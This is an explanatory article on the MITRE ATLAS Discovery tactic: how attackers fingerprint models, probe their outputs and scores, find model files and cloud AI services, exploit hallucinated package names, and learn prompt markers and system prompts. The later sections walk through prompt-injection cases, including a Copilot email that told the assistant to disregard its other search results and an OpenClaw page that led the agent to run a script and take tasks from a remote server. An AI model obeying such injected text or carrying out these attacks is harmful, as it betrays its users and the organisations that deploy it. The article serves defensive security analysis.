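# The MITRE ATLAS Discovery tactic: how attackers learn about AI systems inside a victim environment

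## What does the Discovery tactic cover, and how has it grown?

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a public catalogue of the ways people attack AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains it. Discovery, one of the catalogue's headings, covers how attackers find out which models, files and data a victim's AI environment contains, what instructions the developers gave a chatbot, and what tools an AI agent (a language model that can take actions through other software) can use. Attackers usually use this knowledge to choose and shape their next step.

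### How ATLAS describes an attack

ATLAS takes its layout from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. The top level consists of tactics, which are the goals an attacker has at different stages of an attack, such as getting in (Initial Access) or stealing data (Exfiltration). Below the tactics are techniques, which are ways of reaching those goals, and some techniques have sub-techniques. Every entry has an identifier. For example, AML.TA0008 is the Discovery tactic, AML.T0084 is the technique of finding out an AI agent's configuration, and AML.T0084.001 is the sub-technique of finding out the agent's tools. The July 2026 edition of the data, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), has 16 tactics.

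Each case study breaks an incident or research exercise into steps and gives each step a tactic and a technique. In an early example, included in MITRE's March 2022 data, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks tried to fool a deep learning model that recognises malware by its web traffic. They chose a representative design from a paper on a preprint server (Reconnaissance) and acquired a dataset similar to the target model's (Resource Development). They then trained a stand-in model on about 33 million benign and 27 million malicious packet headers, and deleted fields from malicious headers until the model classed them as harmless (attack staging). Finally, they got the altered traffic past the detector (Defense Evasion). No step is labelled Discovery; the published paper and similar dataset had given the researchers enough to work with.

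MITRE also links mitigations to techniques. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes these as security concepts and classes of technology that can stop a technique from succeeding. One mitigation is logging access to a model.

Since September 2025 each technique has carried a maturity grade as well, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines by the evidence behind it:

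- Feasible: researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: a red team (people who attack a system in order to test it) or a similar demonstration has shown that it works on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- Realized: a real attacker has used it in an actual incident.

MITRE had drawn on these kinds of evidence for years. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2022) lists real-world observations, red-team demonstrations and academic research as the basis of the catalogue, and the grades now show which of them supports a given entry. The grades do not rank techniques by danger. A single incident is enough for Realized, whereas a technique that attackers used quietly every week would stay at Demonstrated until somebody caught and reported a case.

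### A definition borrowed from ATT&CK

MITRE ATLAS defines Discovery as the tactic in which an adversary "is trying to figure out your AI environment." The attacker learns about the system and the internal network, gets oriented before deciding how to act, and explores what is around the entry point and how much of it they can control.

Almost all of this comes from ATT&CK, where MITRE defines the Discovery tactic (TA0007) in the same words, minus "AI". In March 2022, the ATLAS definition also lacked "AI" and read "your environment".

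Before its latest release, ATT&CK listed 34 Discovery techniques, covering such things as user accounts, shared network drives, browser bookmarks and system clocks. ATLAS has nine and leaves most of the others to ATT&CK, since MITRE treats the two catalogues as complementary. An intruder in a company network would presumably use techniques from both. MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020), the forerunner of ATLAS, explicitly told readers to take each tactic as applying to the machine-learning subsystem of a corporate network. The two catalogues may be becoming less separate. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 of ATT&CK, released on 13 October 2026, added AI-focused techniques to the conventional catalogue.

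The inherited text also fits its new subject poorly in places. It ends with the remark that native operating system tools often serve this "post-compromise information-gathering objective". That applies to an intruder who lists the programs running on a machine, but not to someone who types questions into a chatbot, and attackers can carry out most of the nine techniques by questioning a model.

### The border with Reconnaissance and Collection

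Two other tactics also involve gathering information. In Reconnaissance, attackers gather information to plan an operation. In Collection, they gather the material itself, usually to steal it or to prepare a further attack. For example, an attacker who wants a company's fraud-detection model might read the company's technical blog to learn that the model exists, which is Reconnaissance. After breaking in, the attacker might search the company's private model registry to find the model, which is Discovery, and then copy the file, which is Collection.

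Discovery and Collection are harder to separate in real cases. MITRE's definition of Collection includes techniques to "identify sources from which relevant information can be collected", which also describes Discovery fairly well. The individual techniques are easier to distinguish. Finding out which data sources an agent can reach belongs to Discovery, while ATLAS has a separate technique for prompting the agent to fetch the data.

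Reconnaissance is harder to distinguish from Discovery. MITRE defines it as active or passive, and one of its techniques is probing the victim's systems directly. Another is identifying the sources behind a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, which fetches documents from a data store and places them in a language model's input before the model answers. ATLAS counts this as reconnaissance even when the attacker does it by conversing with the system and watching for references to outside data. However, it counts identifying the sources behind an AI agent as Discovery, though the attacker may learn much the same thing in much the same way.

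Only the attacker's position still distinguishes the two. The definition places Discovery after a compromise, but several entries don't require one. An attacker can work out a model's family (its architecture, or the line of models it belongs to) from public documentation, or by sending the model carefully chosen inputs and studying the replies. In MITRE's 2022 data, the text on legitimate access to a model's programming interface already pointed to two Discovery techniques as uses for that access. In a case study on software packages that language models invent, the Discovery step requires only a public model. In another, on Claude Code Action, which lets Anthropic's coding agent work on GitHub projects, Discovery comes before initial access. A passage MITRE added in 2026 describes Discovery as a possible next step after an attacker acquires an agent's configuration files from a public source.

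MITRE seems to apply the Discovery label based on what the attacker learns about an AI system's contents and behaviour, with little regard for where the attacker is. This is partly defensible, because ATLAS has a separate tactic called AI Model Access that includes using a model anyone can query. If that access counts as being inside, then a stranger who asks a company's public assistant about its instructions is performing Discovery. That reasoning doesn't cover an attacker who only reads a public file, or who studies a general-purpose model with no particular connection to the eventual victim. For defenders, this means a Discovery step in a case study doesn't prove that anyone broke into a network, and monitoring the internal network may not detect it.

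### The nine techniques

The July 2026 edition of ATLAS has nine techniques under Discovery. Each is labeled with the kinds of system it applies to: predictive AI, which classifies or scores its inputs; generative AI, which produces text or other content; agentic AI; and "Enterprise", which ATLAS also uses for ordinary corporate-IT techniques such as phishing.

| Identifier | Technique | Creation date | Kind of system | Maturity |
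|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0007 | Discover AI Artifacts | 13 May 2021 | Predictive, generative, agentic | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0013 | Discover AI Model Ontology | 13 May 2021 | Predictive | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0014 | Discover AI Model Family | 13 May 2021 | Predictive, generative, agentic | Feasible |
| AML.T0062 | Discover LLM Hallucinations | 12 March 2025 | Generative, agentic | Demonstrated |
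| AML.T0063 | Discover AI Model Outputs | 12 March 2025 | Predictive, generative, agentic | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0069 | Discover LLM System Information | 12 March 2025 | Generative, agentic | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0075 | Cloud Service Discovery | 14 April 2025 | Enterprise | Realized |
| AML.T0084 | Discover AI Agent Configuration | 30 September 2025 | Agentic | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0089 | Process Discovery | 27 October 2025 | Enterprise | Demonstrated |

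"LLM" stands for large language model. A model's ontology is the set of outputs it can give, such as the classes of object an image recogniser can name. Only T0069 and T0084 have sub-techniques. T0069 has three and T0084 has four, and all seven are graded Demonstrated.

Only one of the nine techniques, Cloud Service Discovery, has reached Realized, and it is among the least specific to AI. MITRE carried it over from ATT&CK and added AI services to what an intruder might look for. Every technique aimed at the model or agent itself is supported only by research or demonstrations.

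### From classifiers to agents

The three oldest Discovery techniques began under Reconnaissance. In October 2020, MITRE and Microsoft released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, with contributions from 11 organisations (Microsoft, *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think*, 2020). The matrix had no Discovery column, and it listed ML Model Discovery, Reveal ML Ontology and Reveal ML Model Family under Reconnaissance. These are the evident ancestors of T0007, T0013 and T0014. MITRE had not yet written descriptions for the two "Reveal" techniques.

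According to MITRE, Cardiff University, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and others joined the work on a second version in spring 2021 and named it ATLAS. The three techniques have creation dates in May 2021. The launch notes, MITRE's *June 2021* (2021), give a total of 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK, but don't show where the three techniques were placed that summer. They were under Discovery by the end of March 2022. That month, MITRE turned its ATT&CK imports into ATLAS entries with their own identifiers and, according to MITRE's *March 2022* (2022), descriptions specific to machine learning. The Discovery entry changed little apart from its identifier.

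The table shows no further additions until 2025 because it lists only techniques that are still in Discovery. In November 2023 MITRE (2023) announced that it and Microsoft had extended ATLAS to generative AI. One entry from that autumn, LLM Meta Prompt Extraction, covered getting a language model to reveal its system prompt, the instructions a developer gives it before the user's input. A copy of the ATLAS data in *MITRE ATLAS Attack Pattern*, from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), shows the entry under both Discovery and Exfiltration in November 2024. MITRE has since removed it from Discovery and renamed it Extract LLM System Prompt. A sub-technique of T0069 covers the same activity within Discovery.

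Two of the three entries dated March 2025 are also older than that. Colter and colleagues announced Discover LLM Hallucinations on 30 September 2024, and the 2024 copy at CIRCL contains both that technique and Discover AI Model Outputs. Only the third, Discover LLM System Information, is missing from it. MITRE now gives the same date, 12 March 2025, to several unrelated entries that were already in the 2024 copy, which suggests that it reworked the file that day and lost the original dates.

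Cloud Service Discovery followed in April 2025. MITRE added Discover AI Agent Configuration in September, with sub-techniques for the agent's data sources, its tools and the events that trigger it. The creation date and the release notes agree for this entry. MITRE developed that month's entries on agents with Zenity, a security firm. It added Process Discovery on 27 October 2025, the same day as a new tactic, Lateral Movement, which covers an attacker's spread from one system to others. The two are related because an intruder who knows what AI software is running also knows where to look for credentials that open other systems. In March 2026 MITRE added a fourth sub-technique on agents, Call Chains, which covers paths in an application's code that lead from a user's input or a model's output to a function that executes it.

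The additions follow a change in what organisations deploy. In 2021 the typical target was a classifier, and attackers wanted to know its type and possible outputs so they could build inputs it would get wrong. With language models, attackers also had reason to learn the developer's instructions and the model's recurring mistakes. With agents, they want to know what the system can access and do, such as whose files it reads, whether it can send email, and what kind of incoming message triggers it. The entries on cloud services and processes reflect the fact that AI now runs on ordinary company infrastructure, where intruders can look for it using ordinary methods.

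Discovery grew from three techniques in March 2022 to eight in September 2025, while ATLAS as a whole doubled from 33 to 66. This growth partly reflects who contributed to ATLAS. A burst of entries on agents came in the month when an outside security firm helped write them, so their timing reflects that firm's focus. Attackers may have started targeting agents earlier, or may still be focused on other systems.

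For the same reason, a creation date does not show when a method was invented. At best, it is the date MITRE catalogued the method, and the March 2025 entries show that it is not always even that. Intruders were listing the processes on compromised machines long before October 2025. The Call Chains entry is dated 30 March 2026 but cites a 2023 paper, *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, so reading the dates as a timeline of attacks would place that method more than two years too late.

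## What can an attacker learn about a victim's models, files and AI services?

Six of the nine Discovery techniques concern the victim's models and the systems they run on. An attacker can query a model or read about it to learn its type, the outputs it can produce and sometimes its confidence score for each one, which is mostly useful for fooling the model. An attacker who already has some access to the victim's computers or accounts can also look for AI files, running AI programs and cloud AI services, mostly to steal models or the credentials for using them.

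### Model family

An attacker with a full copy of a model can calculate which small changes to an input will produce a wrong answer. Attackers without a copy often build a proxy, a model of their own that resembles the target. They work out the changes on the proxy and try the altered input on the real model. According to MITRE, an input that produces a wrong answer from the proxy will probably do the same with the target if the two models are similar enough.

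An attacker who knows the model's family (T0014) knows what kind of proxy to build. Companies often take a public design and train it on their own data, so an attacker who recognises the design can build a proxy from nearly the same starting point. With language models the attacker may not need a proxy, because many products run on the same few models and anyone can query those through the provider. In one case study, researchers wanted to attack an email assistant with a prompt that copies itself from message to message. They first tested prompts on the public interface of the model behind the assistant.

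None of the first 56 case studies in the July 2026 data has a step labelled T0014, partly because of how MITRE labels steps. In a case on machine translation, researchers read published papers to identify the datasets and model designs behind several translation services. They gathered similar datasets and model designs, collected translations from a public application and trained a replica on those translations. Sentences that caused errors in the replica also made the real services mistranslate chosen words, produce vulgar output or drop sentences. MITRE files the reading under Reconnaissance, although its description of T0014 also mentions documentation. Knowledge of a model's design has therefore contributed to successful attacks, but no attacker in these cases worked out a model's family by querying it.

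### Identifying a language model from its answers

Researchers call this kind of questioning fingerprinting. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes white-box fingerprinting, which uses internal information such as a model's weights, from black-box fingerprinting, which uses only queries and responses. An outside attacker normally has to use the black-box kind.

Much of this research is meant for model owners who suspect somebody has copied their work. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes a targeted method in which the owner prepares queries that only the original model and its derivatives answer in a particular way. The owner then sends these queries to a suspicious model and flags it as a likely derivative if enough answers match. An attacker could use the same method to check a guess about a victim's model, but would need a set of prepared queries for each candidate.

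*One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports a more general method, tested on 165 models available through OpenRouter, a commercial service that offers access to many companies' models. The researchers collected answers one token long (a token is a word or part of a word) and recorded how often each answer came up. The frequencies were very uneven, with a median entropy of 1.0 bit, about as much uncertainty as a coin toss. They also differed from model to model. Two halves of one model's answers were about ten times closer to each other than the answers of two different models were.

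The researchers measured closeness with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average and is zero when they are identical. By comparing each model with all the others, they assigned it to the right family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% for chance. They also tested whether the method could confirm that a model was the one advertised. The error rate was 7.3% with all 40 probes and below 11% with eight, which take about a hundred queries. Both rates were measured at the setting where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally common.

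So this method is still unreliable for identifying a model's family from scratch, but it can confirm a guess with fairly little effort. Even an unreliable identification could help attackers, since they can prepare inputs for several likely families and try them all. But a company's chatbot may be harder to identify than a model on OpenRouter, because the company usually adds its own instructions, documents and filters, any of which could change the answers.

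The researchers also found a flagship model, sold under a proprietary brand, whose answers they could not tell apart from those of Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download. If an attacker learned that a victim's service ran on a downloadable model, they could get a copy and prepare the attack offline, where the victim can't see it.

A model's answers can also reveal the software around it. According to *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026), each hardware and software component leaves small numerical traces in the generated text that can identify it. One such component is the inference engine, the program that runs the model. Two widely used engines, vLLM and SGLang, have recently had critical vulnerabilities, so an attacker who identifies the engine knows which ones to try. The attack will fail if the victim has installed the fixes.

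MITRE grades T0014 as Feasible. This now looks a little low for language models, since the OpenRouter test used commercial services and the next grade, Demonstrated, requires only a realistic system. But the researchers were checking what sellers deliver and did not attack anything.

### Model ontology

A model's ontology (T0013) is the set of outputs it can give. Attackers can find it in a configuration file or in documentation, or they can query the model until they have seen every output. The ontology shows what the victim uses the model for. It also matters for targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong answer, because the model must be able to give that answer.

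In the main case, a red team logged in to a commercial face identification service with a valid account and queried its programming interface to find out which people the model could recognise. The team then gathered similar public data, trained a proxy model and used it to design a visual pattern. To make the pattern work in the real world, they used expectation over transformation, which looks for a pattern that works on average when conditions such as angle and lighting vary. They printed the pattern, placed it in front of the system and got the misidentifications they wanted.

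How many queries such a list takes depends on how much each response contains. Suppose a classifier has 100 classes and returns one label per query, and that each label is equally likely every time, whatever came before. When *k* classes are still unseen, the chance that the next query reveals a new one is *k*/100, so the average wait is 100/*k* queries. Adding up the waits gives

100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 519 queries.

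Most of the queries go to finding the last few classes. The attacker sees half of all the classes after about 69 queries and 90 of them after about 226, while the last one alone takes 100 on average. If the service returns five different labels per query, and every set of five is equally likely, the average number of queries needed to see every class falls to about 102. An attacker who can read a configuration file that lists the classes can learn them all by reading it once.

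Real classifiers don't meet these assumptions. Some classes are rare, and one that comes up once in 10,000 random inputs would take an average of 10,000 queries to find. The five labels also tend to be related, so the saving may be smaller. A photograph of one dog breed, for example, will mostly bring up other breeds. But an attacker who guesses the classes and submits a clear picture of each could finish in about 100 queries, even with one label at a time. Without documentation, though, the attacker doesn't know how many classes there are, and so can't be sure they have found them all.

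### Scores and other model outputs

T0063 covers outputs that the system does not need to provide and that are not meant for end users, such as the score a model gives each class. Attackers may find these outputs in logs or API responses.

Scores make it much easier to search for an input that gets past a model. Suppose a malware detector blocks any file that scores above 0.5. If the attacker changes a file and its score falls from 0.97 to 0.91, the attacker keeps the change. If the score rises to 0.98, the attacker undoes the change and tries something else. Dividing the change in score by the size of the edit gives an estimate of how sensitive the model is to the edited feature. Without scores, the attacker would see only "blocked" after each attempt and couldn't tell which edit was better until one got through.

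In two of the case studies, researchers found scores that a security product exposed. In the first, they read patents and watched public talks about Cylance's malware detector, then switched on detailed logging in their copy of the software. The logs showed how it calculated a file's reputation and combined several models. From this they worked out which attributes of a file raised or lowered its reputation. They also found a second model that overrode the main one whenever it classified a file as good. They then added attributes of known good files to malware by hand, and the detector did not flag it.

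The second case involved Proofpoint's email filter, which left its scores in the headers of the emails it processed. Researchers sent many emails through the filter and collected the scores. They picked one that reflected the general safety of an email, on a scale from about 1 to 999, and trained a small neural network to predict it from the words in the message. From this proxy they learned which words made an email look safer, such as "calculation" and "asset", and which made it look worse, such as "software" and "unsub". They then used what they had learned to write malicious emails that got good scores from the real filter and so bypassed it.

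The researchers used the scores differently in the two cases. In the Proofpoint case, they collected scores from many emails to train a proxy. The researchers in the Cylance case didn't need a proxy because they found a design flaw through the logs.

### Models and other AI files

In Discover AI Artifacts (T0007), an attacker searches private sources for models, systems for training and testing data, software repositories and similar material. The attacker may want to steal these artifacts, disrupt them or use them to improve an attack. A stolen model is more useful than any proxy because the attacker can calculate changes to inputs on the victim's own model.

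In the largest search in the case studies, researchers at the security company Trend Micro found over 8,000 private container registries that anyone could reach over the internet. A container registry stores container images, which are packages holding a program and what it needs to run. The researchers downloaded over 20,000 images, totalling several terabytes, without logging in. The images contained 1,453 different AI models for tasks such as recognising faces, identity documents and objects.

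About 70% of the registries also gave strangers write access. An attacker could have altered a model and uploaded it under the original name, and the victim's automatic systems might then have installed it. The researchers show that the registries were open and contained models, but the tampering and installation are hypothetical.

Another case has a weaker Discovery step. A researcher registered an account in a company's name on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Employees believed the account was genuine, joined it and uploaded private models. The researcher put malware into one of the models and used it to access the company's systems. According to MITRE, the researcher "could have searched" for more models there.

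Counting cases by label probably understates how often attackers look for AI files, because MITRE records some of these searches as Collection instead of Discovery. It did so for another exercise, in which a red team entered a network with a valid account, found the target model and its training data, and copied both. The team used them to craft misleading inputs offline, tested the inputs on the live system and then carried out the attack. MITRE also used Collection for a researcher who got into a private code repository of the facial recognition company Clearview AI and found credentials that opened its cloud storage, which held apps, access tokens and raw videos.

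### Running programs

Process Discovery (T0089) means listing the programs running on a computer, which Windows, macOS and Linux all allow with standard commands. The list shows an intruder which AI software the victim uses. Such software often keeps in memory a token, which is text that proves to an online service that the user has logged in.

In a case study on desktop apps for language models, an attacker who already had access to the victim's computer listed the running programs, picked out the language model apps and searched their memory for the token. With it, the attacker could contact the online service as though from the victim's own app and send prompts in the victim's conversations. The attacker could do anything the victim could do in the app, including reading past chats and uploaded files. The attacker could also have changed what the model remembered about the victim, or deleted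 messages to hide the intrusion.

The process list helped here by narrowing the search to a few programs. But an intruder who can read other programs' memory already has a great deal of access, and could steal other credentials the same way. The additional gain from the AI app is the chat history, which may contain things the victim never stored anywhere else on the computer.

### Cloud AI services

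In Cloud Service Discovery (T0075), an attacker finds out which services an organisation has switched on in its cloud account. These may include AI models, and security and logging services that could reveal the attacker.

MITRE's main case, LLMjacking, is based on a real attack that the security company Sysdig reported. The attackers exploited an old flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites, and found cloud credentials on the victims' systems. They then used a tool that checks stolen keys in bulk to see which language model services the accounts included and whether their use was limited. Next they sent the models requests that set the answer length to an impossible value. The error message showed whether the credentials had permission to use the model. The attackers also checked whether the account was recording prompts, which helped them avoid detection.

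After confirming their access, the attackers set up a proxy server, which passes on other people's requests, so that they could sell use of the models to other criminals. Such use could cost a victim thousands of dollars a day. The attackers wanted computing time at somebody else's expense, not to fool the model or steal a copy, and they used Discovery to find out which stolen keys were worth selling. MITRE notes that people use such resale services to copy a model's abilities on a large scale or to generate commands for cyberattacks.

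### Defences and their limits

MITRE proposes three measures that apply directly to these techniques. The first, output obfuscation (M0002), means returning less detail, for instance by withholding scores or rounding them. An older copy of the entry on the third-party site PromptRiskDB also suggests showing fewer results and using broader classes. In the worked example above, an attacker would need about five times as many queries to collect the list of classes if the system returned one label instead of five.

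This doesn't help if the details leak elsewhere, as they did in Cylance's logs and Proofpoint's email headers. Attackers can also succeed without scores. In a case involving Kaspersky's malware detector, researchers ran a collection of files through the product, recorded only its verdicts and trained a proxy on those. They also reverse-engineered the component that extracts features from files on the user's computer. They then designed malicious files to evade the proxy, and most of these also got past the real detector. MITRE's July 2026 edition limits the measure to predictive AI. It would be hard to apply to a chatbot, which has to return text, and the OpenRouter test needed only one token per answer.

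The second measure is to limit the number and rate of queries (M0004). A limit of 100 queries a day would spread the 519 queries in the example over just over five days, giving the defender more time to notice. But it would hardly slow down someone confirming a guess about a language model, which takes about a hundred queries. MITRE acknowledges that limits may not stop attacks that need few requests or run on an offline copy, and that attackers may spread requests over several accounts or use stolen credentials. In the LLMjacking case, a strict quota would not have kept the attackers from finding the models, though it might have reduced the bill.

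For stored models and data, the third measure is access control (M0005), which means that only approved people should be able to reach training data, internal model registries and production models. It would have prevented most of what Trend Micro found, because those registries didn't require a login. It is less effective against an intruder with a valid account, like the red team that copied a model and its training data. It also didn't protect the models that employees uploaded to the fake Hugging Face account, because the researcher owned that account and could read and change everything in it.

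MITRE also runs D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive measures meant to link attacks to suitable defences through the files, programs and other objects each attack involves. It offers little help here so far, because its pages on *Discover AI Artifacts* and *Discover AI Model Outputs*, and those on model ontology and model family, list no such objects.

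## What can an attacker learn from a language model's mistakes and instructions?

Two more Discovery techniques apply only to systems built on language models. In Discover LLM Hallucinations (T0062), an attacker looks for things a model recommends that don't exist, such as software packages, and then creates one so that later users find it. In Discover LLM System Information (T0069), the attacker learns what instructions the developer gave the model and how the application arranges the model's input. This information mostly helps with prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as instructions.

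### Packages that don't exist

Language models sometimes hallucinate plausible names for things that do not exist. MITRE's entry covers packages, commands, web addresses, organisation names and email addresses. The attacker asks a model for recommendations, checks which ones do not exist, creates something under one of those names, and waits for other people to ask similar questions. ATLAS lists the creation step as a separate technique, Publish Hallucinated Entities (T0060). With packages, the attack is known as slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

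Packages are a convenient target because developers get them from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. According to Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), anyone with an email address can upload a package to either, and neither reviews first uploads. A developer who runs an install command copied from a chatbot gets whatever package has the name in that command.

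In MITRE's case study (CS0022), researchers used ChatGPT's public API to request package suggestions and looked for any that were missing from the public registry. When they asked how to upload a model to Hugging Face, the answer was to install huggingface-cli. PyPI had no package by that name, and the real tool is part of the huggingface_hub package. The researchers uploaded an empty package under the invented name and counted over 30,000 downloads. They also showed that several models can produce the same made-up name. The case study's last two steps, in which a user runs malicious code and suffers harm, are hypothetical.

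The count shows that a stranger could register the name and that many requests for the package followed. It doesn't show that 30,000 people would have become victims, because one person can download a package many times, and automatic build systems and security scanners download packages too. It also doesn't show that a chatbot sent all the real users there. People could have guessed the name, since "CLI" stands for command-line interface, which is what the real tool is. The researchers could have estimated this background traffic by uploading a second empty package under a name that no model recommends.

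### How often models invent packages

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) is the main early measurement. It covered 16 models from 2023 and 2024, using 576,000 code samples generated from about 40,000 programming questions. Churilov reports that in this study, an average of 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. *PackMonitor* (2026) gives the overall figure as 19.7% of more than a million recommendations, so most of the recommendations presumably came from open-source models. The researchers found 205,474 different invented names.

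In April 2026, Churilov asked five newer models the same questions and collected one answer per question from each model, 199,840 answers in all. In November, Churilov checked the suspicious names against the live registries.

| Model | Invented share of packages named | Share of answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
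| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions and so named fewer packages, which is why it is worst in one column and best in the other. DeepSeek V3.2, the only model here with downloadable weights, does about as well as the commercial models, which was not true of open models in 2024.

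The commercial models have hardly improved on GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the earlier study, which had a rate of 3.59%. The comparison may even favor the newer models, because the questions became public in January 2025 and the models may have seen them in training. Churilov also removed several kinds of false alarm that probably inflated the older figures, such as flagging a correct import because the module's name differs from its package's name. These corrections lowered the rates in Churilov's own earlier drafts by about a fifth.

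An attacker also needs to know which names recur. The five models invented 2,282 different package names between them, and all five invented 104 of them. Those 104 names, less than 5% of the total, account for about 42% of the times the models named an invented package. An attacker who registered even some of them could reach users of all five models.

The 104 shared names still came up rarely, about 26 times each on average, or once in roughly 7,700 answers. If developers asked these models a million similar questions a day, each name would come up about 130 times a day on average. Some would probably come up far more often, because real developers often ask the same popular questions. Churilov asked each model each question only once, so the results don't show whether a user who repeats a question gets the same invented name.

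### Whether attackers register the names

Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for about six months in 2026, which allowed a test of whether publication attracts attackers. During that time, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%. Names on the public list were registered at about the same rate as the others, but the main test could have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%. One of the 25 packages contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 of the others. At least 23 other names suggested by the models had hosted malware in the past.

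Real attackers have used some of these names, but they may not have got them from a model. More than half of the 104 shared names differ by a single character from a registered package's name, so an attacker trying to exploit typing errors could choose the same ones. MITRE's grade of Demonstrated for T0062 therefore still seems right.

Most of MITRE's mitigations for the technique are for whoever runs the model. They include limits on repeated prompts, filters that block invented content, and instructions or training that make the model less likely to invent things. Limits set by one company won't help much if the attacker can find the same names through another company's model. Churilov estimates that a search of this size costs about $1,160.

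Registries can stop the attack more directly by refusing to register the names. When Churilov sent PyPI an earlier list with more than 100 Python names, its security team replied that existing rules left only 41 of them open to registration.

Checking that a package exists before installing it is not enough, because an attacker may have registered the name. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested a detector on code that locally run models wrote for 300 prompts. The detector looks up each name on PyPI, then uses a classifier to judge the package by its name and registry details. Half of the names it flagged already belonged to packages on PyPI that were low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so a lookup alone would have let them through. A flag from the classifier doesn't prove that a package is malicious.

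### How the model's input is put together

A chatbot application usually sends the model much more than the user's question. It may add the developer's instructions, retrieved documents and tool results, with markers to separate the parts. The markers help the model distinguish instructions from material it should only read. But they are usually just text, so an attacker who can get text into one part, such as by sending an email that an assistant will read, can try to make that text look like another part.

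The three sub-techniques of T0069 cover different things an attacker may want to know for this purpose:

- Special Character Sets (T0069.000) are the markers themselves. With them, an attacker can write text that seems to end one part of the input and begin another.
- System Instruction Keywords (T0069.001) are words with a special meaning to the system, such as the names of functions. An attacker who knows what a search function is called can refer to it by name and try to change how the model uses it.
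- The System Prompt (T0069.002) is the developer's instructions. They show the attacker what the system can do and which rules an injection has to get around.

Researchers at Zenity used markers and keywords in an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot (CS0026), an assistant that can answer questions using a company's emails. They had found that Copilot indexes every email a person receives, even if nobody opens it. They questioned Copilot and learned from its replies which characters separate the parts of its prompt, which label introduces an excerpt from a document, and how it formats citations. They also learned the names of its search function and of the object that represents an email.

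The researchers then sent a user at the target organisation an email containing false bank details for a company, designed to appear in searches for those details. When the user asked Copilot for the bank details, it retrieved the email. The excerpt label inside the email made the false details look like part of a real document. The email also contained instructions for Copilot to disregard its other search results, referring to the search function by name, and to cite the email in the usual format so that the answer would look properly sourced. The organisation could have lost money if the user had paid into the false account, but the case study describes this only as a possibility.

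MITRE calls the trick with the excerpt label False RAG Entry Injection (T0071). The attacker hides the false document inside an ordinary entry in the data store, so monitoring tools may miss it and nobody can delete it directly. They may also be able to fake the document's title, author and date.

Nearly every detail the researchers discovered reappears in the email, so the link between Discovery and the later attack is unusually clear. It is less clear how much each detail helped, because the researchers refined their prompts by trial and error on a separate copy of Copilot, and the case study doesn't include a test of the same email without the label or the function name.

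In case CS0051, researchers used configuration files from the public code repository of OpenClaw, an AI agent, to identify the markers for a user's message, the model's reasoning and the end of a tool's result. They imitated these markers on a web page. When a user asked OpenClaw to summarise the page, it treated part of the text as a message from the user approving an installation script, and ran the script. The script added instructions to a file that OpenClaw appends to its system prompt, so in later conversations the agent fetched tasks from the researchers' server and carried them out.

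### Two entries for reading a system prompt

The System Prompt sub-technique (T0069.002) overlaps with Extract LLM System Prompt (T0056), which MITRE removed from Discovery. In both, the attacker may get the prompt by questioning the model or reading a configuration file, but the purpose differs. T0056 belongs to Exfiltration, and MITRE describes the prompt there as valuable intellectual property. T0069.002 belongs to Discovery because the attacker wants to understand the system and get around its safeguards.

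An attacker can have both purposes at once, and a defender who sees somebody extracting the prompt usually can't tell which applies. Oddly, MITRE grades T0056 as Feasible and T0069.002 as Demonstrated, although the attacker may do the same thing in each. For T0069 and its sub-techniques, MITRE recommends limiting what developers publish and controlling access to stored prompts and to the model. For T0056, it recommends instructions and training that make the model refuse, and controlled attacks on one's own system to see what leaks. Only guardrails, which here means filtering what goes into or comes out of the model, appear under both, so a defender who looks up only one entry would miss much of the advice.

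### Whether a system prompt should be secret

MITRE advises developers to keep prompt templates and model configuration out of public view, restrict access to stored prompts, and block replies that reveal hidden instructions, markers or function names. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, puts much less weight on secrecy. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to consider the system prompt a secret or use it as a security control. Some developers publish such material anyway, as OpenClaw's developers did with its configuration files.

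OWASP argues that a leaked prompt is dangerous mainly when the developer has put something in it that belongs elsewhere. For example, a banking chatbot's prompt might limit transactions to $5,000 a day. If nothing else enforces the limit, an attacker who learns about it can try to get the model to ignore it. Knowing the limit won't help the attacker exceed it if the bank's payment software checks every transaction. A password in the prompt is a risk even if the prompt hasn't leaked, so OWASP recommends keeping passwords in systems that the model can't read directly.

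OWASP also argues that attackers can work out many of the rules just by using the application. It gives no measurements, but the Copilot case supports the point, since the researchers found the markers and function name by studying replies. A filter can block a reply that repeats the instructions word for word, but hiding which requests the model refuses is much harder, because every refusal gives the attacker some information.

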